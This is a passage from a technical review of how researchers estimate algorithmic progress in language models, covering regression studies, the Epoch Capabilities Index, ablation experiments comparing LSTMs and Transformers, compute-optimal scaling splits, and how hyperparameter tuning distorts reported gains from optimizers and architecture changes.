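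The relationship could also run the other way. A lab with much better methods may be able to release the leading model with a modest dataset, so it has little reason to pay for a larger one, while a rival with worse methods has to compensate with more data. In that case, the estimate of β is too low and the estimate of β_year is too high, so the method overstates progress.

Whitfill checked the size of the effect by simulating losses, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues and an assumed true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously because they depend on how much he assumed labs differ.

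Whitfill's evidence that the real bias is upwards comes from comparing values of β. Experiments that keep the method fixed and vary only the inputs give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. If their β is too low by a factor of nine and β_year is right, they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument".

The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, so 2.7× a year becomes about 1.12× a year, and the total falls from 22,000× to roughly 3×. That is difficult to reconcile with head-to-head comparisons such as the 61× for translation, which covers one task and only three years. At least part of the gap in β arises because the controlled experiments allowed for an irreducible loss, while Ho and colleagues set it to zero. Omitting it makes the total loss appear to fall more slowly with both data and time, so β and β_year shrink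 together and their ratio may not change much. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The full ninefold correction is therefore probably too large, but the underlying problem remains, and nobody knows whether it biases the estimate up or down. Whitfill suggests randomly assigning compute or methods in experiments, or finding an outside event that changed how much compute labs used but not how good their methods were.

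He also noticed a bug in the study's code, but fixing it barely changed the results. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with updated data leaves the central estimate at 3× a year but widens the 95% interval to 1.5× to 64×.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text reveals little about what recent models can do after post-training, and most individual benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model m scores on a benchmark b according to

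score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope, unrelated to the α in the loss formula, that says how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models link the benchmarks they took.

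The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, so Ho and colleagues set its zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this index rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

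A single number hides some differences. On a coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicts, and on one that involves images several of them did worse. Still, the scale gives researchers a long series of scores to set against training compute. Ho and colleagues assume the relation

C_m = k · ln F_m + b

where F_m is the training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. They estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they worked out b for every other model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor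 of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, each year.

The weak point is k, because it is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives k = 0.20 and progress of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and 20×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result, but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried several other methods on the same data:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Range |
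|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, models with the highest capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from the Llama families, models with the highest b | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models together, models with the highest capability | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| k from all models together, models with the highest b | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Models of similar capability compared directly | 10× | 2–400× |

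The low figures in the middle of the table are known to be biased downward. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through all models attributes some of the benefit of better methods to compute. This makes k too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The regression on compute and date is meant to separate the effects of compute and methods, but this is difficult because compute also rose over time. The estimate from the Llama families avoids this problem, but it relies entirely on 12 models from one company.

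All the rows that use k also assume that progress raises b without changing k, so that the scaling curves are parallel. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The estimate in the last row of the table comes from a different method. For each narrow band of capability, Ho and colleagues found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then drew a line through them. They put little trust in the result. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses almost the same calculation as its main one and argues that it is the most intuitive.

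The analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025, with capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. It estimates a separate rate of progress for each capability level. The median rate is 16× a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given capability level halves every 2.9 months. A weighted average of the logarithms of these rates, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives about 60× a year, or a halving every two months. After considering other evidence, the author expects about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

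Estimates of this kind can be badly wrong when a line has few points. One capability level gave a rate of 30,000× a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, progress would be 5¹², or more than 200 million×. Errors in the compute estimates also don't cancel, because the method picks out the models with the lowest compute at each level, so it tends to select models whose compute was underestimated and drop those whose compute was overestimated.

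Even with perfect data, estimates from published models would measure only the rate of catching up. If one lab needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a capability for the first time, and another reaches it a year later with 5 × 10²⁴, catch-up progress is 20×, the ratio of the two compute budgets. Progress at the frontier is how much further the new methods would take a lab that still uses 10²⁶ FLOP. Measuring this requires a comparison with how the old methods would have performed at compute budgets nobody tried with them. Epoch AI points out that data on released models cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques available at the time.

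The two rates can differ a lot, and one reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, a gain of more than 30× for someone catching up. But a lab whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP can't expect to surpass it by distilling it into another model of 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation reduces the compute needed for a capability only if some larger model already has it, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train that larger model. Followers also know that the capability is possible, and they may find it easy to improve on a pioneer who trained inefficiently.

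Changes whose gains grow with scale have the opposite effect, because a comparison among small, cheap models can miss much of their value at the frontier. On balance, the catch-up rate is probably higher than the frontier rate at present, because distillation and synthetic data have become so common. The catch-up rate is the right quantity for estimating how soon smaller developers will be able to achieve a dangerous capability, while the frontier rate matters more for estimating how quickly the best models would improve if training budgets stopped growing.

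### A best guess, and what it contains

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, collected the available estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. The central estimates for pretraining range from about 3× to 20× a year, and their uncertainty intervals together span 1.1× to 300×. His best guess for all training compute, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says his answer might change from day to day.

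He believes progress is fast partly because different approaches all suggest it, but several of them use the same Epoch AI estimates of training compute, so they are less independent than they look. Another reason is a comparison of two models with about the same training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the difference works out to progress of 2× to 5× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar figure from the prices that companies charge for running models. The price of a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year, or about 3× a year after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

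Forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether progress is 3× or 10× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research by AI systems could keep accelerating with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. The model's rate of efficiency progress comes from studies like these. Research keeps accelerating in 49% of all simulations, in 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

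These studies measure the improvement left over after accounting for training compute, which includes several things besides better algorithms. Ho argues that 10× a year is therefore not the rate at which researchers invent better algorithms, and compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but its design does not look different enough to explain such a factor.

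The residual includes gains from better data. Ho and colleagues (2024) could not separate the effect of cleaner training text from that of methods that learn more from the same text. Experiments that vary data and model recipes separately are a better guide to data's share. Their fit attributed more of the gain to data efficiency than to parameter efficiency, but Ho has since reported that small adjustments to the fitting procedure could reverse this. Distilled models and models trained on synthetic text from a larger model also add uncounted compute to the residual. Developers may also have become better at preparing models for benchmarks without improving them as much elsewhere. Ho thinks this is a reason to be more sceptical of the fast estimates, but only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

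The effect of compute growth can also end up in the residual, because changes such as the Transformer bring larger gains at larger compute budgets. Ho considers this and better data the two main explanations for the fast rates, but he is not sure that their effects are large enough. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, including distilled models changed the main estimate only from 6× to 5×, although developers often don't disclose which models they distilled. Scale also can't easily explain the most recent gains Ho considered, because capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely reason.

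## Experiments that remove one change at a time

An estimate of total progress from published models does not show which changes produced it. Ablations measure the effect of individual changes by reverting one component of a finished model at a time. Gundlach and colleagues ablated several well-known changes to language models to see whether they could account for the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. At the small scale of their experiments, they could account for less than 100×. They attribute most of the rest to two changes whose gains vary with compute.

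### Reverting one component

The researchers started with a "modern" Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, roughly 100,000 times smaller than the largest version of Llama 3. They trained it on web pages, using 20 tokens of text per parameter, as the Chinchilla study recommended. In each experiment they reverted one component, tried several learning rates, and compared how much compute the modified and unmodified models needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

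The comparison uses a loss of 5.3 because that was the lowest loss every version of the model reached. At this loss, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens (e^5.3 ≈ 200). The modern Transformer reaches it with around 10¹⁵ FLOP.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
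| Place of normalization | After each layer's calculation | Before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05× |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW | 1.67× |

SwiGLU uses one set of numbers to control how much of another passes through, and the 1.17× figure accounts for the extra parameters this requires. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors the model compares by an angle that depends on their positions, so the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. RMSNorm simplifies layer normalization by not subtracting the average.

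Some of these figures depend on the experimental set-up. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to vary with the length of the text, and they used sequences of only 128 tokens. Other estimates they cite for this gain range from 1.1× to 1.7×. The optimizer result depends heavily on tuning, and they could hardly get stochastic gradient descent to work with batches of more than 128 sequences. RMSNorm and the newer learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more stable, which a compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure.

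### Four changes that are worth less than their product

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer, which reverts the activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule all at once. The modern versions' separate gains are 1.17× for the activation function, 1.44× for position encoding, about 2× for the two normalization changes combined, and slightly more than 1× for the schedule. The product of these gains is 3.55×, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× more efficient than the Retro one. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

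The second mismatch adds no new evidence. The 21.7× is the same 3.55× multiplied by a gain of about 6× from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. The prediction and the measurement both include that gain, so both predictions are too high by the same factor of about 2.7.

The factor of 2.7 also depends on how one reads the data. The gains for most single components come from individual training curves, while Gundlach and colleagues took the joint gains from smooth scaling curves fitted to many runs. In a footnote, they give the joint gains from individual training curves as well, which are 2.7× for the four changes and 5.9× from the LSTM to the modern Transformer. The other figures in this table follow by division:

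| | From fitted scaling curves | From individual training curves |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Retro Transformer | about 6× | 2.2× |
| Retro to modern Transformer | 1.33× | 2.7× |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 7.9× | 5.9× |
| Predicted gain for the four changes, divided by the measured gain | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The right-hand column is the fairer test because it uses the same kind of evidence for the separate and joint gains. In that column, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total by only about 30%. The two readings can differ this much because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. At a loss of 5.3, a difference of about 0.2 is enough to change the reading from 1.33× to 2.7×.

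Either way, the product of the separate gains exceeds the measured joint gain, which in an ablation suggests that the changes are complements. Gundlach and colleagues adjust for this in their total by reducing the logarithm of each separate gain by the same factor, so that the gains multiply to the joint gain. On the 1.33× reading, rotary encoding's gain falls from 1.44× to about 1.09×.

The table also gives only mixed support for their conclusion that progress is concentrated in a few big steps. At this small scale, most of the gain comes from the Transformer itself according to the fitted curves, but slightly more comes from the later refinements according to the training curves. The evidence for concentration therefore has to come from larger scales.

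### The widening gap between LSTMs and Transformers

To measure the effect of scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight widths. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 11 million. The LSTMs had a plain one-layer design, with settings from a leading 2017 study. The researchers put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for both designs. They switched off dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting, because one LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9 without it.

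The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the gap between them widens with compute. Epoch AI reports that in the first version of the study, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The Retro and modern Transformers had almost the same exponent, and the gap between Adam and stochastic gradient descent also stayed roughly constant. Of the changes tested at several scales, only the switch from LSTM to Transformer clearly became more valuable as compute increased.

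They extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is where the long-run trend for notable models stood in 2023, although the largest training runs of that year used far more. With the published fits, the modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM trained with compute C is roughly

f(C) = 365 · (C / (1.3 × 10²²))^0.28

An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP therefore performs as well as a Transformer trained with 365 times less. If the Transformer has the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead, the LSTM needs x times as much, where x satisfies

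x / (365 · x^0.28) = 1

x = 365^(1/0.72) ≈ 3,600

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) provides some independent evidence that the exponents differ. It trained LSTMs and Transformers to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of voice commands. The exponents were 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, and the LSTMs did better at small sizes. The difference is proportionally smaller than for the text models, so a tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 1.4 rather than 1.9. If the advantage on text started at 7.9× and grew at the rate for speech, it would reach about 64× instead of 365× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

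The text experiments may also have understated the Transformer's advantage because they used short sequences. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI study behind the Kaplan split, compared LSTMs and Transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs predicted the early tokens in a passage as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, so their models had little chance to benefit from distant text.

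The gap is specific to old LSTMs and does not extend to every network that processes text one token at a time. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, across 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. At every budget, xLSTM reached a lower loss than a Transformer based on Llama 2. Beck and colleagues think this is because xLSTM needs less compute to use earlier text, which leaves more for the rest of the model. Some of them work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. They also used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which a Transformer's attention requires a relatively large amount of compute.

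Even so, attention may not have been the only way to get such a large gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's gain against a plain LSTM, and a better recurrent network might have achieved much of it.

### Dividing compute between model size and data

The other change whose gain varies with scale is the move from the Kaplan split to the Chinchilla split. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla loss formula, without training any models, to calculate how much compute a lab would waste by following the Kaplan split.

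*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended that the number of parameters N should grow in proportion to C^0.73. Training compute is about 6·N·D, where D is the number of training tokens, so a lab that follows this rule has

N = k · C^0.73

D = C^0.27 / (6k)

where k is a constant. Putting these into the Chinchilla formula gives the reducible loss under the Kaplan split:

R(C) = A · (k · C^0.73)^(−α) + B · (C^0.27 / (6k))^(−β)

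With the best possible split, the reducible loss is K · C^(−γ), where K is another constant and γ = αβ/(α + β). The compute-equivalent gain is the lab's budget divided by the budget that reaches the same loss with the best split:

f(C) = C · (R(C) / K)^(1/γ)

The Chinchilla study's own constants include α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which make γ about 0.154. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, with a reducible loss of 0.526. The best split under the formula is about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, with a reducible loss of 0.431. Raising the ratio of the losses, 1.22, to the power 1/0.154 gives a gain of about 3.7×.

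The formula also explains why the gain shrinks before it grows. Below about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the Kaplan rule makes models too small, and above that it makes them too large. At very large budgets, almost all the avoidable loss comes from having too little data, and the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute.

Later studies traced the error in the Kaplan rule to its reliance on small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), and a fixed-length warm-up period. The real gain from correcting it was probably smaller than 3.7×, because labs didn't follow the rule exactly. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* observed that hardware constraints typically led researchers to train smaller models for longer than the rule recommended, which moved them towards the Chinchilla split before it was published.

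### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total of 3,360× for 2012 to 2023, which works out at about 2.1× a year over 11 years. The total is the product of 352× for moving from the LSTM to a Retro Transformer with the Kaplan split, 3.7× for the better split, and 2.6× for everything else. The first two factors make up 88% of the total on a log scale. The 2.6× is close to the product of the measured 1.33× for the four refinements and an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts.

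The 22,000× estimated by Ho and colleagues is about 6.5 times as large as this 3,360×. Better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens could explain much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of about 3× for datasets and up to 1.7× for tokenizers, which would reduce the gap to about 1.3× if these gains were independent of the rest. But closing the gap would be weak confirmation, because the 22,000× is so uncertain that 3,360× is well within its range.

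The first version of the study gave a total of 6,930×, with a factor of 725× from the move from LSTM to Transformer. The current version, from November 2026, roughly halves both numbers, though the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still has the higher total. The combined log share of the two scale-dependent changes stayed almost the same, because halving a factor of several hundred makes little difference to its logarithm.

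The 3,360× figure is harder to interpret. The calculation multiplies the gains from the scale-dependent changes, each measured at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Under the exact rule for combining gains, the second change must be measured at the smaller budget that is sufficient after the first. A Transformer needs only about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and at that smaller budget the better split is worth about 1.1×, rather than the 3.7× used in the calculation.

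Comparing the two ends of the path directly avoids this problem. Both fitted curves already assume a sensible split of compute, so no Kaplan correction is needed, and the only remaining factor is the assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts. With the LSTM's budget fixed at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the total is 365 × 2, or about 730×. With the newer model's budget fixed, the LSTM has to match a dense Transformer trained with 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, and the total is about 9,400×. The published 3,360× lies between these two.

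### How much depends on extrapolation

All these totals extrapolate the curves across another five orders of magnitude of compute, since the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds the evidence for scale-dependence substantial but not conclusive, partly because the dependence might itself change with scale. He understands from Hans Gundlach, the study's first author, that the experiments were small because compute was limited.

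A small error in an exponent can have a large effect on the estimated gain. If the gain is 7.9× at the bottom of the range but the LSTM's exponent is 0.072 instead of 0.067, the Transformer's gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 175×, not 365×. With an exponent of 0.062, it is about 760×.

The result also depends on the anchor, the point on the curve that is held fixed while the exponent changes. In this example, the anchor is a gain within the tested range. If the constants A and B of the two power laws are held fixed instead, the curves pivot at a budget of one FLOP, and the same change of 0.005 moves the gain by a factor of about 15 in either direction. The sensitivity analysis by Gundlach and colleagues gives a range of 485× to 35,860× for the total, and a far wider range with a different anchor. The narrower range includes 22,000×, so the 6.5× gap to Ho and colleagues is well within the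 study's uncertainty.

The tuning of the LSTMs is another weak point. The Transformer's exponent agrees with at least one careful study of similar models, which found values between 0.092 and 0.106, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Researchers took several years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that an extensive search over settings at every size might improve the LSTM curve.

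The assumed 2× gain from mixture-of-experts may also be too low. If the gain were the 7× that Tian and colleagues predicted at 10²² FLOP, the total would rise to about 11,800×, and the share of the two main changes would fall from 88% to about 77%. However, the 7× figure is for a good recent design, and the models of 2023 probably gained less.

None of these problems overturns the basic finding that gains measured at 10¹⁵ FLOP can differ greatly from gains at the frontier. Forethought used the first version's figures to estimate progress without growth in training compute. Between 2017 and 2025, the measured gain was 21,400× with the historical growth in budgets, but it would have been only 155× if budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of the 155× gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

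### Testing changes at two sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) studies the same question with published results and somewhat larger models. It divides changes into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until compute budgets are large.

They estimate a gain of 20× to 50× from the paper that introduced the Transformer. A basic Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to beat the best earlier system for English-to-German translation, which had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of 23×. For English to French, a larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match a group of convolutional networks that had taken 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52×. The fits of Gundlach and colleagues would give the modern Transformer a gain over an LSTM of about 87× and 190× at the two older systems' budgets. The translation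 ratios would be expected to be lower, because the older systems were better than a plain LSTM and the Transformers lacked later refinements. But the translation ratios come from real training runs at budgets that Gundlach and colleagues reached only by extrapolation.

Sanderson and colleagues also classify sparse attention and mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent, and rotary encoding and layer normalization as compute-independent. Henry Josephson, a co-author, wrote for Epoch AI that compute-dependent changes account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain. In log shares, the middle of the study's ranges gives about 88%. This happens to match the share that Gundlach and colleagues found for a different list of changes.

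Sanderson and colleagues added one change at a time to a small copy of GPT-2. They did this at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and trained every model for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the changed model needed. A gain below 1× means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Smaller model | Larger model |
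|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Multi-query attention is their clearest example of a change that is worthwhile only at scale. In ordinary attention, the model looks up earlier text through several "heads", each with its own stored summary of every token. Here the heads share one summary of each token, which saves memory but makes the lookup less flexible. The smaller model needed about 49% more compute with this change, while the larger one needed only 7% more.

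The trend fits the theory, but multi-query attention saved no training compute at either size. Its main benefit is in running the finished model, where it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 in the original tests. This saving matters more as models get larger and texts get longer, but measures of training compute do not include it.

The results for the larger model are also hard to reconcile. Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones, ended with a loss of 3.418, clearly better than the plain model's 3.542. A model that ends with a lower loss after the same number of steps must have reached the plain model's final loss earlier, so its gain should be above 1×, not 0.96×. Multi-query attention has the same problem on a smaller scale, with a final loss of 3.535. If the losses are correct, both changes already helped at 110 million parameters.

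Layer normalization and rotary encoding helped at both sizes, but the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank as the model grew. The combined gain fell from 3.48× to 1.80×, although the larger model had only about twice as many parameters. This may be because the runs were short. They lasted 50,000 steps, while full training of the larger model takes about 600,000, and a change that mostly speeds up early learning will look better in a short run. Two sizes and one training length are too few to tell whether the gains would level off or disappear.

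Sanderson and colleagues added changes to a plain model instead of removing them from a finished one, so their experiments also provide a different way to check whether gains multiply. The three separate gains multiply to 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger one, only 5% to 7% above the measured joint gains. When researchers add changes one at a time, a product slightly above the joint gain suggests that the changes overlap a little. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues suggested instead that changes reinforce each other, although both groups tested position encoding and normalization. Both effects may be small, since the like-for-like reading of the ablations left a discrepancy of only 30%.

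## Head-to-head tests and the effect of tuning

Every compute-equivalent gain compares two methods as somebody tuned them. Tuning means choosing the hyperparameters, the settings that a model does not learn in training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Suppose that with its actual settings the old method needs w_old times the compute it would need with the best settings, and the new method needs w_new times. Then

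measured gain = true gain × w_old / w_new

Researchers who propose a method usually tune it harder than the method they compare it with, so w_old tends to be the larger of the two. An optimizer with a true gain of 1.1× will appear to give 2.2× if the baseline wastes half its compute. Multiplying published gains compounds the error. If five papers all compare their changes with this baseline, each gain includes the 2× that better settings alone would have given, so the product is inflated by 2⁵, or 32×.

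### Old designs with better settings

By 2017, several newer networks had beaten the LSTM in published tests. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retested the LSTM against two of them, the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, a design found by automated search. The researchers gave all three designs the same parameter budgets and used a program to search for the best settings, mainly the learning rate and the strength of dropout at different points in the network. One search took about 1,500 trials. The table shows perplexity (e raised to the loss, so lower is better) on Penn Treebank for models of 24 to 28 million parameters.

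| Design | Earlier published result | Result after the new search |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Tuning and other details of the set-up lowered its loss by about 0.17, more than twice the 0.075 by which it had trailed NAS. Random variation between runs changed perplexity by only about 0.4. The LSTM also won on a set of Wikipedia articles, and on a third dataset the three designs were nearly equal. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the inventors of the Recurrent Highway Network had already tuned it thoroughly. They compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not equal compute, so their results don't convert directly into compute-equivalent gains. Still, a list of advances compiled from the published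 scores would have included two that were probably not advances.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one codebase, with one training recipe, at about 220 million parameters. Most of the changes did not improve performance. One explanation the paper considers is that a change may help only in the set-up where its inventors tried it, or may rely on details of their code.

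Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters, scoring each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They first trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds, which gave a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six changes raised the score by more than two standard deviations, six lowered it by more than two, and seven fell in between. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two improvements remained statistically significant. The larger was 0.9 points, and the smaller came from HybridNorm, which failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

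The results also depended on the measure of performance. A model with sigmoid attention, which drops the usual requirement that attention weights sum to one, had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks.

A shared recipe prevents researchers from favouring their own method, but it can put new methods at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues did no tuning for individual changes, so a change that needed a different learning rate had a high w_new and looked worse than it was. Their result is good evidence of what happens when a developer adds a change to an existing recipe, but weaker evidence of what the change could do once the developer had adjusted everything else to it.

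### Optimizers and batch size

Adam's advantage over stochastic gradient descent (SGD) depends heavily on batch size. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a Transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64, 256 or 1,024 sequences. For both optimizers, they tuned the learning rate and momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. SGD matched Adam at the smallest batch size and fell further behind as batches grew. It outperformed Adam in one run with a 1-billion-parameter model and batches of 16 sequences.

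All the runs at 160 million parameters processed the same number of tokens, so they used about the same compute, but the number of steps ranged from about 40,000 with the smallest batches to 2,500 with the largest. Adam makes more progress per step when the batch is larger, while SGD's progress per step hardly changes. Adam's gain over SGD in training compute is therefore about 1× at a small batch size and much more at a large one. This may also be why Gundlach and colleagues had trouble with SGD at larger batch sizes in their ablations. Developers need large batches to keep many chips busy at once, so much of Adam's practical value is in shorter training times.

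*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, several with reported speedups of 2×. Many of the earlier papers had used the same training recipe, taken from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, raising just the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

The study tuned every optimizer separately, in three phases:

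1. For models of 130 to 520 million parameters, vary one hyperparameter at a time and keep any value that lowers the loss by more than 0.003, until nothing improves.
2. Identify the hyperparameters whose best values change with the size of the model or dataset, and tune only those in further settings.
3. Fit a formula to the best values and use it to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, a full search at that size improved on the formula's choice by less than 0.003.

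Wen and colleagues fitted AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens at each model size, then calculated each optimizer's speedup by using the fit to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match its loss. Compute is proportional to tokens when the model is fixed, so this is nearly a compute-equivalent gain. No optimizer's speedup exceeded about 1.4×. The best optimizers, including Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of treating each parameter separately. Their speedup was about 1.3× for models below 520 million parameters, but only 1.1× at 1.2 billion. They also need up to about 10% more computation per step, which could cancel most of a 1.1× gain. At 1.2 billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 67.0 with Muon and 67.2 with AdamW.

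A fit to the results predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That is a long extrapolation, and Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, used a variant of Muon to train its much larger model Kimi K2. This suggests that Muon still had an advantage in Moonshot's set-up, though it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

Even the ranking of optimizers depends on the test conditions. Muon did best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Rankings also changed within a single run as the learning rate fell, so a comparison halfway through could pick the wrong winner. A concurrent benchmark found that an optimizer called Mars beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the other study's smaller batches.

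### AlgoPerf

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, built AlgoPerf to make such comparisons fairer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes three problems AlgoPerf has to solve and reports an experiment on each.

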